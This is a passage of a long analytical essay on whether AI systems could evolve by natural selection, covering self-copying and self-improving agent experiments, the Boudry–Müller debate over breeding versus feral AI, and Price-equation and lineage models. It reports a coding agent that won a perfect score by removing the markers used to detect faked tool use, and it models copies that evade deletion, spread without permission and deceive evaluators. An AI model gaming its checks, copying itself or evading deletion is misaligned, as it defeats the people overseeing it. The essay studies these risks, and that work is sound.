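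But Gilestro chose the examples, and each lineage continued whether it did well or badly. In another test, the best lineage replaced the worst after every generation. Average accuracy rose sooner but ended at almost the same level, 80.4% compared with 79.6% without this selection. Selection had little lasting effect because every lineage was scheduled to learn every skill anyway. Selection might matter more if lineages chose different examples and never caught up with each other.

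Continued training on older examples probably helps a model keep earlier skills. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model wrote its own training examples and updated its weights with them, with no added safeguard against forgetting. Its performance on earlier tasks gradually declined as the updates accumulated. A lineage of models that chose its own training examples could forget how to copy itself, unless it kept practicing this skill or left the copying to a separate program.

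Producing variation in a capable model can also take much less computation than Hintze's teaching experiment suggests. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) attached eight adapters to one unchanging model with 7 billion weights, four to write programming problems and four to solve them. After every ten training steps, software replaced the lowest-ranked adapter in each group with a child, made by altering one highly ranked adapter or combining two. This took seconds because an adapter takes up tens of megabytes, compared with tens of gigabytes for the model. After training, the average adapter solved 27.0% of the problems on a test of recent competition programming, compared with 17.3% for an adapter that had trained alone on problems it wrote. The comparison does not separate the effect of selection from that of having some adapters write problems for others to solve.

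Random changes to these adapters did not endanger reproduction, because the outside software did all the copying. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes an outside algorithm that combines, mutates and selects adapters. In both systems, as in Hintze's block-catching lineage, useful variation was possible because mutation mostly left the means of copying intact.

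*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, simulates a world in which each agent uses a language model to decide whether to move, gather food, take energy from others or spend energy on a child. The child inherits its parent's personality traits with random changes. An agent's behavior can therefore affect how many descendants it leaves. However, the simulator creates the children and mutates the traits, and no agent changes the weights of its language model.

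| Experiment | What offspring inherit | Where differences come from | What determines who reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hintze, main population | A text that trains a new model | The parent's sampling errors | A fixed computing budget |
| Gilestro, without replacement | An adapter | Training on examples Gilestro chose | Every lineage continues |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | An adapter | Training, and changes by outside software | Rankings from matches between adapters |
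| *TerraLingua* | Personality traits | Random changes by the simulator | Energy and the agents' decisions |

None of these experiments let a capable model copy itself, choose what to train the copy on, and leave more or fewer descendants as a result. If most of the changes from fine-tuning did harm, selection might favor lineages that stopped fine-tuning, as it favored the 12 populations that stopped mutating. But a model that tested its copies before letting them reproduce could discard the harmful changes, and might benefit from continuing to fine-tune. An experiment could test which lineages do better by giving those that stop and those that continue the same amount of compute and counting their working descendants over several generations.

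## Finding out who controls reproduction

In most of the experiments with language models, people wrote the software that selected which variants reproduced. Companies make similar decisions about their products. One major objection to the evolutionary argument is that AI systems are therefore selected differently from wild organisms, so they could satisfy all of Lewontin's conditions and still evolve toward obedience.

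### Darwinian spaces

A population can satisfy Lewontin's conditions fully or only barely. In the book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith therefore asked how closely a population resembles the clearest cases of natural selection. He located each population in a *Darwinian space*, an imaginary space in which every dimension measures one feature that affects what selection can achieve. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, lists several of these dimensions:

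- how accurately offspring copy their parents
- whether specialized parts do the reproducing, as eggs and sperm do in animals
- whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness
- how much success depends on an individual's own features and how much on accident

The clearest cases do well on all of these, with copying that is accurate but not perfect. Marginal cases fall short in different ways. Most computer viruses copy themselves but never mutate. Cells in a growing body multiply, but not because some are fitter than others. Empires grow at different rates without having distinct offspring.

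Boudry and Friederich place AI development well away from the clearest cases, for two main reasons. Developers borrow ideas from rivals, so a new model inherits features from many sources besides its direct predecessor. More importantly, people direct the process by choosing what to change and what to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the second choice matters more. Even if every mutation were random, a breeder who kept only the gentlest dogs would get gentler dogs.

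The borrowing is less reassuring than the direction, because a method of evading deletion could pass between unrelated AI lineages, just as gene borrowing among bacteria helps antibiotic resistance spread.

### Domestication and ruthless markets

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Hendrycks shows that AI systems meet the minimal conditions of variation, heredity and unequal reproduction, which domestic animals also meet, but then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of blind selection. The objection is sound. Owners have long killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding, and this harsh selection produced docile animals.

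Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. Commercial AI models easily meet it. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 copied itself faster than its rivals. But domesticated systems can still be dangerous. An army that kept only its deadliest autonomous weapons would be breeding them, just as people bred some dogs to fight.

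Competition between companies doesn't necessarily undo this control. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. A fiercely competitive market can therefore select for docile AI if customers, regulators and courts punish companies whose AI isn't docile.

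This example also suggests that a market would fail to do so when customers don't suffer the harm a product causes. An airline's customers are on the plane, so they suffer from its mistakes, but the owner of an AI agent that cheats other people may profit from the cheating. Such a market could favor agents that obey their owners and harm everyone else, which would still be domestication.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from aircraft in other ways. It has so many uses that regulators cannot list all the ways it might fail, and engineers do not fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich compare this to plant breeding before modern genetics, when a new potato variety might turn out to be poisonous. They argue that this limited understanding makes breeding riskier but does not make selection blind.

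Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands the selection criteria and hides its selfishness to pass. They reply that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. That counts against the claim that selection created the first selfish AI, but a theory of selection doesn't have to explain where a trait first came from. Training might produce a few deceptive models by accident, and selection could then make them more common. Their stronger reply is that deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no convincing reason to expect this.

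Their reassurance does not extend to AI systems that reproduce without supervision and compete for computing time and money. This could begin accidentally or deliberately. They add that intelligent AIs free of human control might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind.

However, planning would not necessarily stop selection for copying. If one group of AIs plans to limit its numbers and another plans to expand, the second will outnumber the first unless something prevents it. Planning protects against this only if some planner can control the other lineages' reproduction as well as its own.

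### Drexler's objection

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argues that the comparison with organisms fails. An animal must survive to reproduce, so its abilities evolved around survival. In machine learning, parameters (the weights), architectures, training procedures and datasets are selected for how well they perform tasks, not for the system's own persistence.

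Drexler adds that many AI systems have no lasting body to preserve. One application may use dozens of models for a few seconds each, and many copies of a model may receive the same update based on their combined experience. Training also uses bad intermediate versions of a model to determine which way to adjust the weights, whereas an organism that dies young contributes nothing to its species' later design.

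Ordinary training mostly adjusts one set of weights over and over, with no population of variants competing to leave offspring, which is a good reason not to expect it to produce a survival drive. But people choose among whole systems after training, when they decide which models to install, copy or retire. Drexler recognizes this and compares it to breeding domestic animals, whose useful traits often make them less fit in the wild. His objection is therefore about what people currently select for, and does not show that whole AI systems cannot undergo selection.

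Drexler also acknowledges that self-preserving behavior could arise in other ways, including reinforcement learning, imitation of people in the training data, and economic pressure. He worries most about successful domestication, in which people select systems for being pleasing. Such systems could damage human judgment, as social media feeds designed to hold attention have done, without ever copying themselves.

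### How the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents

The dispute moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, when Müller and colleagues published their distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios. They also argued that some current techniques were "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replied that their most innovative example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, was still plainly breeding. The system's rule for choosing parents shows he was right.

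In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent could edit its own code but not the model's weights. In each of 80 iterations, the system chose a parent from an archive of agents. A separate language model proposed an improvement based on the parent's failures, which the parent then made in a copy of its own code. The system added the new agent to the archive if it could still edit code and discarded it otherwise.

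An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on *a*, the share of test problems it solved, and *n*, its number of working children. The system gives each agent this weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible agents. One factor in the weight rises with the agent's score, most steeply near 50%. The other falls with every working child, so having many offspring lowers a parent's chance of being chosen again.

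| Test score | Working children | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.050 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 |

An agent that solves half the problems and has one working child is less likely to be chosen as a parent than a childless agent that solves 40%. With nine working children, it has about the same chance as a childless agent that solves 20%, the original agent's score. An agent with a perfect score cannot become a parent.

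The penalty applies to a prolific parent but not to its whole lineage. Suppose an agent with a score of 50% has one child that scores the same. The parent's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the child has a weight of 0.5, for a total of 0.75. If the child is broken, the lineage stays at 0.5. A heritable tendency to produce working children would help a lineage grow, provided the children also scored well. About 51% of the new agents in the main experiment could still edit code, so there was room for improvement.

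An agent cannot gain by trying to reproduce more often. The outer program, which the agents cannot edit, makes one child each time it selects a parent. It also runs the agents in isolation, with time limits. Code that made an agent copy itself constantly would not earn the agent extra places in the archive, and would probably lower its score by wasting time.

The researchers deliberately penalized agents for having children because they wanted to explore many lines of improvement. This is close to the opposite of a regime in which the most prolific variant takes over. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, compared with 39.7% when the system always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. On a second test, the results were 38.0% and 30.0%, respectively.

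Later systems use other rules for choosing parents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a possible parent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, rather than by how many descendants it has. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also change how they improve themselves. The main experiments keep the rule for choosing parents fixed, but an appendix describes an attempt to let the system improve that rule too. If agents controlled this rule outside a laboratory, and nobody could overrule them, it would be much harder to justify calling the arrangement breeding.

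### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues object that the domestication argument assumes central control. When developers publish a model's weights, thousands of users can copy and modify them for their own purposes, which the biologists think looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way, with countless farmers and dog owners making their own choices and producing many different breeds. He argues that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type.

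Boudry is right that having many breeders does not make selection blind. But users who want different things from a model can still favor the same traits, since most will prefer one that is easy to install and runs on their computers. Darwin used the term unconscious selection for a similar process, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Users of open models may control every act of copying without anyone controlling how the population changes over time. The original developer also cannot recall the copies.

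### Whether control selects for escape

Müller and colleagues' most important evolutionary argument, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes it, is that any imperfect attempt to stop AI from reproducing will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be central, absolute and complete.

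Suppose, for example, that a million ordinary copies of an AI agent are spreading without permission, along with ten copies of a variant that is harder to detect. In each round, every copy makes five more and then shuts down. If no copies are deleted, both types grow fivefold per round, and the evasive variant stays at about ten in a million. Now suppose defenders delete 90% of the new ordinary copies but only 70% of the new evasive ones. Each ordinary copy then leaves 0.5 survivors on average, and each evasive copy leaves 1.5. After 20 rounds, about one ordinary copy and 33,000 evasive ones remain.

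The defenders removed nearly all of the original population and still failed. After five rounds, the total would have fallen from a million to about 31,000, which would have looked encouraging. Only a separate count of the evasive variant would have shown the problem.

But control can work without being perfect. In this example, any variant shrinks if defenders delete more than 80% of its new copies, because each copy then leaves fewer than one survivor on average. If they deleted 85% of the evasive copies, both types would die out. People eradicated smallpox even though vaccination never reached everyone. Control must be strong enough to shrink the most evasive variant, including any that appear later. Rapid deletion also helps, because a smaller population has fewer chances to produce a new way of escaping.

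Selection for escape also requires heritable differences among the copies. If all the copies are identical, those that survive a round of deletions do so by chance.

Boudry accepts the argument about escape and thinks AI systems will probably reproduce in the wild at some point, through accident or malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. That history is only modestly reassuring, because although some viruses alter their own code, people write most new ones. It mainly shows how defenders cope with human attackers, and is weaker evidence about a population that could produce and test its own improvements.

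### Breeding for intelligence

The April paper also argues that AI differs crucially from livestock in what it is bred for. Farmers bred animals for milk, meat or fur, none of which made the animals better at escaping. AI developers breed for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because they have more of it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that as AI improves, it will become more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

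Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. In his view, a desire for dominance would have to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Boudry is right, as the chess example illustrates, that greater intelligence alone does not show that a system will try to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent would need much the same skills to copy itself as it needs to do useful work. If something else supplies the motive, such as a badly chosen goal or a criminal's instructions, the more capable agent will be harder to stop.

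In July 2026, PNAS published a commentary by Boudry and a reply in which Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. For example, an agent that can rent servers without asking is more useful to a busy owner and has one less barrier to copying itself. But developers, like breeders, can select for more than one trait. They could test whether models resist shutdown and reject every one that does, however well it codes. Whether control erodes depends on how reliable such tests are and how much performance developers will give up for them.

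### What breeders can see

Müller and colleagues doubt that tests of outward behavior will be reliable enough. In a small example of the problem, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect faked tool use. This took only two rounds of modification, while another lineage reached 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and reported that such cheating was more frequent when they left it visible.

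People controlled every step of reproduction in this experiment, yet an agent that had not solved the problem got the highest score under their scoring rule. Selection can therefore favor the wrong thing even when people are in control. The researchers did find the trick and could see it in the agent's code, but a change among billions of weights would be much harder to recognize.

In his July response, Boudry likens judging AI by its behavior to dog breeding, but the comparison leaves out speed and scale. A breeder could watch a few litters grow up before choosing which animals to breed, whereas an AI company can put the same undetected fault into millions of running copies within days.

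The two sides also disagreed about whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", a comparison with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the virus's lineage had evolved in the wild for a very long time, which AI has not. Müller and colleagues agreed that AI may only be at the first steps, but said their point was that stricter regulation could have limited the known routes by which animal diseases reach people. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes in advance, and expects the dangerous kinds of feral AI to be just as hard to predict.

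They therefore agree that AI systems that escaped today would not have a long history of selection for living without people. A reader of Boudry's essay added that feral dogs keep many traits of their domestic ancestors, and suggested that feral AI would keep some of its trained docility. This is plausible for exact copies but less certain for agents that can retrain themselves, because one round of fine-tuning can change behavior far more than one generation of breeding changes a dog.

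### Signs that control has changed

Rana and Singh, responding to the debate, propose asking whether an AI system can "become a lineage". They would check whether it can:

- start new copies by itself
- pass on changes
- generate new variants
- come under pressures that favor some variants over others
- reach outside resources such as cloud computers

These properties show that a change of regime is possible, but not that it has happened. The Darwin Gödel Machine has heredity, variation and selection, yet its researchers decide when reproduction stops.

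Evidence of an actual change would have to come from the population itself:

| Observation | In a breeder scenario | In an ecosystem scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts new copies | People, or software they can stop | Existing copies, without effective permission |
| What happens when people stop making copies | Numbers fall | Numbers hold steady or grow |
| Which variants leave the most working descendants | Those that people prefer | Those best at finding computers and avoiding deletion |
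| What repeated deletion does | Removes the unwanted variants | Leaves variants that are harder to delete |

The second observation is the most decisive, because new escapes can maintain a population of unauthorized copies that couldn't sustain itself. Suppose ten copies of an agent escape from companies every week, and each runs for a week and leaves an average of 0.8 working copies. The number of escaped copies will settle at 50, with 40 successors and ten new escapes replacing them each week. A steady count of 50 therefore doesn't show that the population is self-sustaining. If the companies stopped the leaks, the average number would fall below one in 18 weeks. If each copy left an average of 1.1 successors instead, the population would keep growing after the leaks stopped, until something else limited it.

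Copying without human approval each time is weaker evidence that humans have lost control. Cloud software already starts extra copies of programs when demand rises, and this is still breeding if the owner sets the rule and can switch it off. A manager who approves every request from an agent without reading it has formal control but isn't selecting anything. A practical test is to refuse some requests and shut down some copies, then check whether the agents get computing time in another way.

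People can control the reproduction of some copies of a model while other copies reproduce on their own. For example, a company might carefully manage a million copies while a few hundred stolen ones reproduce on other people's servers. The company's records would show nothing unusual, so an investigator would have to trace the stolen copies separately and find out whether their descendants were producing working copies of their own.

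## Calculating which variants spread

The Price equation describes how one round of reproduction changes a population. Predicting change over many rounds also requires assumptions about what later copies will be like. In April 2026, Kenneth Harris published a model with such assumptions for AI systems that design their own successors.

### The Price equation

George Price, a former chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published the equation in 1970. It follows from definitions alone, as Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, shows:

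1. Each parent has a trait value *z* and makes up a share *q* of its generation. The trait's average, E(*z*), is the sum of *qz* over all parents.
2. The parent's offspring make up a share *q′* of the next generation. The parent's relative fitness is *w* = *q′*/*q*. Relative fitness always averages 1, because the shares in each generation add up to 1.
3. The offspring's average trait value is *z* + Δ*z*, where Δ*z* is the average difference between them and their parent.
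4. The new average is the sum of *q′*(*z* + Δ*z*), which equals the sum of *qw*(*z* + Δ*z*), or E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).
5. Subtracting the old average leaves E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Since E(*w*) is 1, the first two terms are the covariance of *w* and *z*.

The result is:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The covariance measures the change due to selection. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring than average. The other term measures the change due to transmission, meaning any systematic difference in the trait between parents and their own offspring.

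For example, suppose variant C leaves three copies per round and variant D leaves two. Let *z* be 1 for every C and 0 for every D, so that the average of *z* is C's share of the population. If the variants start with equal shares, the average number of copies is 2.5, so C's relative fitness is 3/2.5 = 1.2 and D's is 0.8. E(*wz*) is half of 1.2, or 0.6, and subtracting the initial average of *z*, 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.1. All copies match their parents, so the transmission term is zero and C's share rises from 50% to 60%.

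If C's share is *p*, the same calculation gives an increase of *p*(1 − *p*)/(2 + *p*). C gains another 9.2 percentage points in the second round, but only about half a point in the eleventh, when it already makes up 98% of the population. Its copying advantage hasn't changed, but the population has little variation left for selection to act on.

The equation does not predict that C will keep leaving three copies. Critics have compared it to a footballer's advice to win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner accepts that it is not a forecast, but argues that it is useful as a general definition of selection. To use it, an investigator must specify what counts as one individual, which population it belongs to, which trait matters and what counts as reproductive success.

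Whether a variant spreads can depend on which population is counted. Suppose data center X runs 80 Cs and 20 Ds, while data center Y runs 20 Cs and 80 Ds. Three copies replace each C and two replace each D, but X's owner deletes 60% of all new copies. C's share rises from 80% to 86% in X and from 20% to 27% in Y, yet it falls from 50% to 47% across both centers. Selection within each center favors C, but selection between the centers outweighs it because most Cs are in X, where most new copies are deleted.

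### When C's copies turn into D

Now let a fraction *u* of C's copies turn into Ds, perhaps because developers retrain them. Each C leaves 3(1 − *u*) Cs and 3*u* Ds. Selection still adds *p*(1 − *p*)/(2 + *p*) to C's share, but transmission subtracts 3*up*/(2 + *p*). These effects cancel when 1 − *p* = 3*u*, so C's share settles at 1 − 3*u*.

In the earlier retraining example, *u* was 20%. In the first round, selection adds 10 points to C's share and transmission subtracts 12, so C falls to 48%. Its share eventually settles at 40%. If *u* is one third or more, C's share settles at zero.

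Biologists call this kind of limit an *error threshold*. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains it with two types of organism, in which the faster-reproducing type mutates into the slower one. Each type's replacement rate is its number of offspring multiplied by the share that do not mutate. The faster type persists only while its replacement rate is higher than the slower type's.

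The threshold of one third assumes that D copies itself perfectly. In one of Bull and colleagues' examples, the two types also leave three and two offspring, but the slower type mutates half as often as the faster one, and its mutants die. The faster type then persists until half of its offspring mutate, at which point both types have a replacement rate of 1.5.

C can avoid disappearing if some of D's copies turn into Cs. If half of C's copies turn into Ds and 1% of D's copies turn into Cs, C settles at about 3.6% of the population. Developers who retrained C's offspring would therefore also need to watch for agents that rediscovered C's method of copying.

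### When people delete C's copies

Deletion works differently because a deleted copy does not add to the number of Ds. If people delete a fraction *d* of C's copies before those copies can reproduce, each C leaves 3(1 − *d*) working copies. C's share still rises toward 100% if *d* is below one third, because each C then leaves more than two working copies, and it falls if *d* is above one third. The table compares the two kinds of loss, starting with one C and one D.

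| Fraction of C's copies lost | Cs left by each C | C's eventual share if lost copies turn into Ds | C's eventual share if people delete them | Number of Cs after ten rounds, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 59,049 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 70% | 100% | 20,589 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 40% | 100% | 6,340 |
| One third | 2 | 0% | 50% | 1,024 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 58 |
| Two thirds | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

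Retraining and deletion leave the same number of Cs, but retraining looks much more effective if one considers only C's share, because it also produces more Ds. If each C is dangerous, the number of Cs matters more than their share, and that number grows unless C loses at least two thirds of its copies. When losses are between one third and two thirds, C's share falls while the number of Cs still rises.

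The more a variant copies itself, the larger the share of its copies people have to delete to stop it from spreading. A variant that leaves ten copies per round gains on D if people delete less than 80% of them, and its numbers grow if they delete less than 90%. These figures assume that people delete none of D's copies. Deleting the same fraction of both variants would reduce their numbers without affecting their shares.

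The deletion rate may also depend on how common C is. If the fraction of C's copies that people delete is always half of C's share of the population, C's share settles at two thirds. At that point people delete a third of C's copies, which leaves two, the same number D leaves. These calculations also treat all Cs as equally easy to delete, but Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) observes that deletion favors replicators that are better at evading it.

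### Fisher's theorem and average fitness

The biologist Ronald Fisher's *fundamental theorem of natural selection* describes how selection affects a population's average fitness. According to Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, selection by itself changes average fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variance that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that selection must raise average fitness because fitter variants become more common.

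Variants that copy themselves exactly pass on everything, so all of their variance in fitness contributes to the increase from selection. The Price equation then gives a simple version of the theorem, with the number of copies as the trait. In each round, selection raises the average number of copies by the variance in that number divided by the average. For equal numbers of C and D, the variance is 0.25 and the average is 2.5, so the average rises by 0.1, to 2.6.

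But the theorem leaves out changes in the environment, including those the spreading variant causes. *The purpose of adaptation* gives the example of a population in which selfish individuals do better than others, but everyone does worse as selfishness spreads. Average fitness falls because the worsening social environment lowers it by more than selection raises it.

The same could happen if C made its third copy by using computing time that other agents needed. If every agent, including the Cs, makes 0.2 fewer copies per round for each rise of ten percentage points in C's share, C still rises from 50% to 60% in the first round. Selection adds 0.1 to the average number of copies, but the lost computing time subtracts 0.2, so the average falls from 2.5 to 2.4. C eventually takes over because it always makes one more copy than D. Each C then makes two copies per round, whereas each D made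 three when there were no Cs.

The variant that spreads may slow the whole population's growth, so slower growth in the total number of agents is not evidence that selection for copying has stopped.

### Harris's tree of programs

Many biological models assume that mutations are random and roughly reversible. Harris argues that AI systems designing their successors would produce strongly directed change, and replaces random mutation with a tree of possible programs. The tree starts with one program and branches into every successor it might design, then into their successors, and so on. No branch leads back to an earlier program. If a program copies itself, the copy counts as a new program in the next generation.

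In this model, people control the *fitness function*, the rule that decides how many resources go to each program's descendants. AIs control what those descendants are like. Each generation follows from the last in three steps:

1. Multiply each program's share of the population by its fitness.
2. Divide the result among the program's possible successors, according to its probability of designing each one.
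3. Rescale the shares so that they add up to 1.

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine builds a smaller tree of this kind, in which only agents that can still edit code are allowed descendants. But it keeps old agents available as parents, whereas in Harris's model a program survives into the next generation only through its successors.

A program's immediate fitness may be a poor guide to its eventual success. Harris therefore defines the *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation in the long run. If a program has *n* descendants after *s* generations, its lineage exponent is the value that *n* raised to the power 1/*s* approaches as *s* grows. Like the geometric mean that Sober recommends for fluctuating fitness, it accounts for the way growth compounds over generations.

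For example, one program might make ten copies at once, each of which starts a line that grows 1.5-fold per generation. Another might make two copies, as do all its descendants. The first program has more descendants for six generations, but after 20 generations it has about 22,000 and the second has more than a million. Their lineage exponents are 1.5 and 2. The first program's ten initial copies don't affect its exponent because that burst happens only once.

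A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. If every program's exponent exists, the share of any branch with a lower exponent than the original program's shrinks toward zero. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has one slightly better successor and one slightly worse, and the steps halve in size each generation. Only the line that improves every time keeps its share, because later steps are too small to make up for an early bad one.

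Even when two lineages have equal exponents, one can displace the other. In another of Harris's examples, one lineage has a constant fitness of 1, while the other's fitness approaches 1 from below. Both have an exponent of 1, but the second lineage's share of the population shrinks to zero. A lineage may also have no exponent if its growth rate switches between two values for ever longer periods. Two such lineages can alternate, with each in turn making up nearly the whole population.

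### A lineage can win and lose its trait

A prolific program's descendants can become the majority even if most of them are less prolific than it was. When half of C's copies turn into Ds, the first C has about 2,957 living descendants after ten rounds and the first D has 1,024. The first C's lineage then makes up 74% of the population, but only 58 of its members are still Cs, so the tendency to make three copies is disappearing.

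Lineage records could therefore mislead an investigator who checked only which ancestor had the most descendants. Harris calls a trait heritable only if every successor of a program with that trait also has it. Membership of a lineage is always heritable in this sense, but C's copying habit is heritable only if *u* is zero.

Experiments with coding agents show a similar gap between a program's own performance and its descendants'. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) compared the scores that different systems use to choose parents with the best result each parent's descendants later achieved. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores had a correlation with later success of only 0.29 (1 would be perfect) on bug-fixing tasks and 0.38 on a second set of coding problems.

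The researchers' system instead pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. This measure's correlations with the outcome they were predicting were 0.78 and 0.63, after they excluded the results most directly tied to that outcome. The final agent solved 56.7% of the 60 bug-fixing tasks, two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which solved 53.3%. The correlations are better evidence than this small gain that a parent's own score can be misleading.

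This measure reflects how well descendants code, while the lineage exponent reflects how many there are. Developers can connect the two by giving more offspring to parents with successful descendants. The University of Cambridge's *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (2026) describes a later system that also chooses parents this way, so an edit can count in an agent's favor even if it does not immediately raise the agent's score.

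### When fitness rises in the model

Fitness does not have to rise in Harris's model, because every program might design successors worse than itself. Lineages cannot return to earlier programs in the tree, so selection would then favor only the least bad successors. Harris therefore examines what happens under two further conditions.

The weaker condition is that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of designing a successor as fit as itself or fitter. The population's long-run growth factor is then at least η*f*\*, where *f*\* is the upper limit of the fitness that programs in the tree can reach. This minimum may be very low. If η is 10% and *f*\* is 3, it is 0.3, so the population could still shrink by 70% per generation. Average fitness can also keep rising and falling instead of settling.

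The stronger condition, *locking*, requires every program to have at least a fixed chance η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and produces only locked copies of itself. Harris proves that if reachable fitness also has a finite limit, the population's average fitness converges on that limit and nearly all programs end up close to it.

With a limit of 3 and η at 10%, the population can be divided into locked programs with a fitness above 2.8 and all other programs. The locked group multiplies by more than 2.8 per generation. The other group multiplies by at most 2.8. Even if some of its programs have a fitness of 3, at least 10% of their offspring join the locked group, which leaves at most 2.7 per parent. The locked group therefore takes over. The same argument works for any threshold between 2.8 and 3.

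Locked programs eventually make up almost the whole population, much as nonmutating models took over some of the populations in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. In Harris's model, however, locking preserves good designs while the search for better ones continues among the other programs. If every program were locked at the start, the population could not produce better ones.

Locking is more plausible for AI systems than for organisms, because a computer can copy weights and code exactly. But the copies must also keep the same fitness. If a company retires old models whenever it releases new ones, the old models' fitness falls to zero and the condition fails. The theorem also doesn't specify how long selection takes. If the best locked programs so far have a fitness of 2.9 and their rivals multiply by 2.8 each generation, the locked programs need about 20 generations to double their numbers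 relative to their rivals.

If fitness has no upper limit, locking guarantees less. Average fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values, but a large part of the population may have little or no fitness at any given time. This can happen when each new fittest program outgrows all earlier ones but most of its successors fail. With η at 10%, almost 90% of the programs could be failures. Harris leaves open whether average fitness could repeatedly fall back to low values.

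### When deception adds to fitness

Even if a population is guaranteed to converge on high fitness, this is good for people only if fitness matches what they want. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of contributions from its capability and from deceiving its evaluators. Capability and deception can occur in any combination and evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. If locking holds and fitness has a limit, the population converges on the highest reachable levels of both capability and deception.

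This is because the highest total requires the highest value of each part. If capability contributes at most 2 to fitness and deception at most 1, the most capable honest program has a fitness of 2, while an equally capable program that deceives as effectively as possible has a fitness of 3. These match the fitnesses of D and C, so the deceptive program gains share at the same rate as C.

Harris's result depends heavily on adding the two contributions. If evaluators caught and deleted more than a third of the fully deceptive program's copies before they reproduced, the honest program would outcompete it. Deception might also make a program worse at its work. The result shows what follows if deception helps a program spread, but how much it helps in real AI development is an empirical question.

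Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated tests instead of human judgment. This could remove the selection for deceiving people, but Harris acknowledges that programs might still exploit faults in the tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers for detecting faked tool use was scored automatically. Automation would therefore help most where the tests are hard to cheat.

High average fitness also offers little protection if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe. A failure rate of one in a million still means ten failures among ten million programs. Harris proves that the population's expected usefulness converges along with its fitness only if a program's expected usefulness has limits and changes smoothly with fitness. Even then, the population's expected usefulness may converge on a low value.

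### What the model leaves out

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. It leaves out communication and coalitions among AIs, strategic interaction between lineages, and how people and AIs respond to each other's behavior. In the model, programs cannot change how they design successors in response to the state of the population. The tree also excludes merging two programs or reusing part of an earlier one.

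In the model, if one lineage develops a better way to copy itself, the others have to develop it independently or lose share. Real developers and agents can borrow such methods from each other, so the model may overestimate how much a single lineage would dominate and underestimate how fast prolific copying would spread.

The model leaves out interaction, which could bias its predictions in either direction. It gives each program a fixed fitness, but a real copier's success may depend on how many others are competing for the same computers, or on whether security teams have noticed it. A lineage that copied itself quietly while rare and then expanded quickly would not fit the model, nor would one that lost its advantage as soon as it became common enough to attract attention.

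The model also tracks shares of a population rather than counting individual programs, so a successor with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being designed still receives a tiny share, which can then grow. A real population of a few thousand agents would probably never produce that successor. The highest fitness reachable in the model may therefore be far above anything real agents find before hardware runs out or people change the rules.

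The model's most important assumption for prolific copiers is that people set the fitness function. As with the tax software, a tendency to self-copy gains nothing in the model unless people reward it by giving the program's descendants more resources. To apply the same mathematics to copies that spread without permission, an investigator would have to replace the fitness function with measurements of how many working descendants each variant leaves in the environment where it runs.

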